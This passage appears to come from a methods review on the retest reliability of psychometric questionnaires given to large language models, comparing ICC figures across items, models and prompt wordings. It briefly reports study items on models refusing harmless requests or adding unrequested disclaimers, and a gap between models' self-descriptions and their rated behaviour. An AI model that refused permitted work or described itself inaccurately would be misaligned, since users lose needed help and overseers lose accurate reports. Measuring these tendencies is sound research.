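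### Items as the unit of a retest figure

A whole model's answers often look very consistent when it repeats a questionnaire. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires on personality, moral views and social attitudes, with 157 items in all. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each completed the set five times in Chinese and five times in English, at the provider's default temperature. Each item was sent as a separate request, so the model's earlier answers were not in its context.

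Shao and colleagues calculated an intraclass correlation known as ICC(3,1):

ICC(3,1) = (MS_R − MS_E)/(MS_R + (k − 1) × MS_E)

Here k is the number of repeats (five). MS_R measures how much the row averages differ, and MS_E measures the variation that remains after allowing for differences between rows and between repeats. The "1" means the figure describes a single answer rather than an average of five. The formula measures consistency, so it would still give a value of 1 if the repeats were identical except that every answer was one point higher in the second run.

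Shao and colleagues calculate each item-level figure for one model in one language, using items as the rows of data where a study of people would usually use people. The figure is high if the model repeatedly rates the same items high and the same items low. Most models had high figures. The two versions of GPT-5.4 were near the top, while Kimi-K2's figures were lower but still substantial.

A test-retest figure computed across items can be high even when models hardly differ. Suppose a model's expected answers have a variance of 1.5 across items, the nine models' expected answers to any one item have a variance of 0.2, and sampling noise has a variance of 0.1. The ICC across items is then 1.5/1.6 = 0.94, while the ICC across models for one item is 0.2/0.3 = 0.67, although the amount of noise is the same. If all nine models had identical expected answers, the ICC across items would still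 be 0.94, but the ICC across models would be 0.

In Twin-2K-500, the item averages had a variance of 226.49. If a researcher correlated one person's two sets of answers across items without subtracting those averages, the expected correlation would be about 0.70. This is higher than 0.612 because differences between items then count as stable variation. It is only a rough benchmark for the nine models, because the questions were different and the people had four weeks between occasions.

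Unanswered items complicate the model figures further. Shao and colleagues let models reply "N/A" when a statement had no equivalent for an AI, and repeated a request up to five times if the model gave no valid answer. If the fifth attempt produced a number, they recorded it as the model's answer. This can hide instability, because a model that usually declines an item but occasionally rates it looks the same as one that always rates it.

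After these attempts, 13% of all items still had no answer, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 in English the share was 45%. The ICC uses only items answered in all five runs, so for DeepSeek in English it covers at most 55% of the questionnaire. These may well be the items DeepSeek answers most consistently.

Shao and colleagues also tested for differences between models. They trained classifiers on four of the five repeats and had them identify which model had produced each questionnaire in the fifth. From the ratings alone, the classifiers were right about 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. The models therefore differed in ways that recurred from run to run. Classifiers trained on one language and tested on the other were right at most 78% of the time. The differences between models could come from their values, or from equally stable response biases and other habits.

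### Models as the unit of a retest figure

A researcher who wants to rank models needs to know whether the models keep the same relative positions when tested again. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires designed for people to 50 models, treating each model as one respondent. Each model answered each item once per prompt condition at temperature 1. Under a neutral prompt, one weighted combination of the 45 questionnaire scores explained 47.1% of the variance between models.

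The researchers deliberately kept the sampling noise. They argue that independent noise weakens the correlations between items, so it would tend to hide a shared pattern rather than create one. A combined score can also be far more repeatable than the individual answers in it. Suppose 50% of the variance between models on an item comes from sampling noise, 20% from a tendency that affects all the items, and 30% from a stable reaction to that item. Single answers then have a retest correlation of 0.50, while averages of 30 items have a retest correlation of (0.20 + 0.30/30)/(0.20 + 0.30/30 + 0.50/30) = 0.93.

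Exact agreement between repeated answers is another measure, and it can differ sharply from a correlation. If every model answers 1 with a probability of 0.9 and 2 with a probability of 0.1, a model's two answers match 82% of the time, but the correlation across models is 0 because they all have the same answer probabilities. Agreement on an item that almost all models reject is therefore a poor guide to how well the item separates them.

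A repeatable combined score may also measure something other than the traits the questionnaires are named after. Plisiecki and colleagues found that their combined score partly reflected how readily models claimed to have subjective experiences and how socially desirable their answers were. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34. The published intervals around such scores come from resampling the questionnaires while keeping every answer fixed, so they measure how much a model's score depends on the choice of questionnaires, but not how much it would change if the model answered again.

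*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces a questionnaire written specifically for language models. Its 300 items cover behaviors such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Of these, 240 are rating items and 60 describe a scenario with four possible actions. The 25 models answered every item 30 times, at temperature 1 and in a fresh conversation each time. Contreras used 100 of the rating items to score five characteristics, including guardedness and verbosity, with 10 to 29 items for each.

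The correlation between runs was at least 0.965 for these scores. How consistent this makes a single run depends on whether the correlation is between single runs or averages of several runs. If it is between two single runs, one pass through the questionnaire ranks the models in almost the same order as another. If it is between two averages of 15 runs, the correlation between single runs would be only 0.65, because averaging removes most of the noise. Each score from a single run is already an average of at least ten items.

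Changing the question format produced unrelated rankings of the same models. Contreras compared ratings with scenario choices meant to capture the same tendencies, and found an average correlation of −0.067. The scores were also poor predictors of behavior. When 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, their ratings correlated at only 0.09 on average with the models' descriptions of themselves. For guardedness, which the raters judged most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

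The human and model figures therefore describe different comparisons:

| Figure | Compared across | Held fixed | Answers behind each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues, 0.612 | Pairs of a person and an item | Item wording | 1 |
| Shao and colleagues, ICC(3,1) | Items, for one model and language | Prompt and language | 1 |
| Contreras, at least 0.965 | Models | Prompt and items | 10 to 29 items in each run |
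| Contreras, −0.067 | Models | Intended tendency, but not format | Several items, each averaged over 30 runs |

Putting 0.612 next to 0.965 and concluding that models are more consistent than people would confuse single answers with averages over many items.

### Running the same prompt again or changing the wording

Running the same prompt again changes little except the random numbers used to select tokens. The wording, option order and implied persona stay the same, so their effects recur and count as stable. A response bias like the one Meyer and colleagues measured also recurs and counts as stable. Suppose a model agrees with a statement 90% of the time under one wording and 20% under another. With the first wording, it agrees about 27 times in each of two sets of 30 runs. The two averages match closely, but you couldn't tell from them that the model would agree only about 6 times in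 30 with the second wording.

Changing the wording tests whether two forms of the question agree, but the answers still contain sampling noise. A low correlation between forms could come from either source. Running each form twice makes it possible to separate them:

corrected correlation = correlation between forms / √(retest of form 1 × retest of form 2)

In the set of 2,000 answers, this raises the correlation across personas with a new wording from 0.48 to 0.91, the value calculated earlier for answers without sampling noise.

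The correction matters much less for the two formats that Contreras compared. Token probabilities were available for seven of the models. For these, the averages over 30 runs correlated at 0.999 with scores calculated from the probabilities. Little sampling noise remained, so noise is unlikely to explain the correlation of −0.067. However, the two formats may measure different tendencies, because a scenario isn't a paraphrase of a rating item. Contreras did not test controlled paraphrases.

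Shao and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of wording. Their Prompt A began "You are now completing" and the name of the questionnaire, while Prompt B began "Please complete the following". Prompt B also reworded the instruction to choose one option, but the items and the other instructions stayed the same. Scores changed relatively little for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, and more for other models. The questionnaire on moral views was the most sensitive. Because only part of the instructions changed, these results may understate the effect of rewording the items themselves.

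Model updates and sampling noise can also affect this comparison. The researchers ran Prompt A in April 2026 and Prompt B in late June, so a provider could have updated a model in between. They also summarized the differences as absolute values, which average above zero because of sampling noise even if the wording has no effect. If a score has an SD of 0.05 between runs of the same prompt, two runs will differ by about 0.056 on average. Running both prompts several times in each month would separate the effects of wording, model updates and sampling noise.

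Getting a figure comparable to the human 0.612 from data like these would require a different analysis, in which the researcher takes one answer per model and item in each of two runs, subtracts each item's average across models, and correlates the deviations between runs across all model-item pairs. Using the same prompt for both runs would match the human study's fixed wording. The researcher could also use Prompt A for one run and Prompt B for the other to see how much of that stability remains when the instruction changes.
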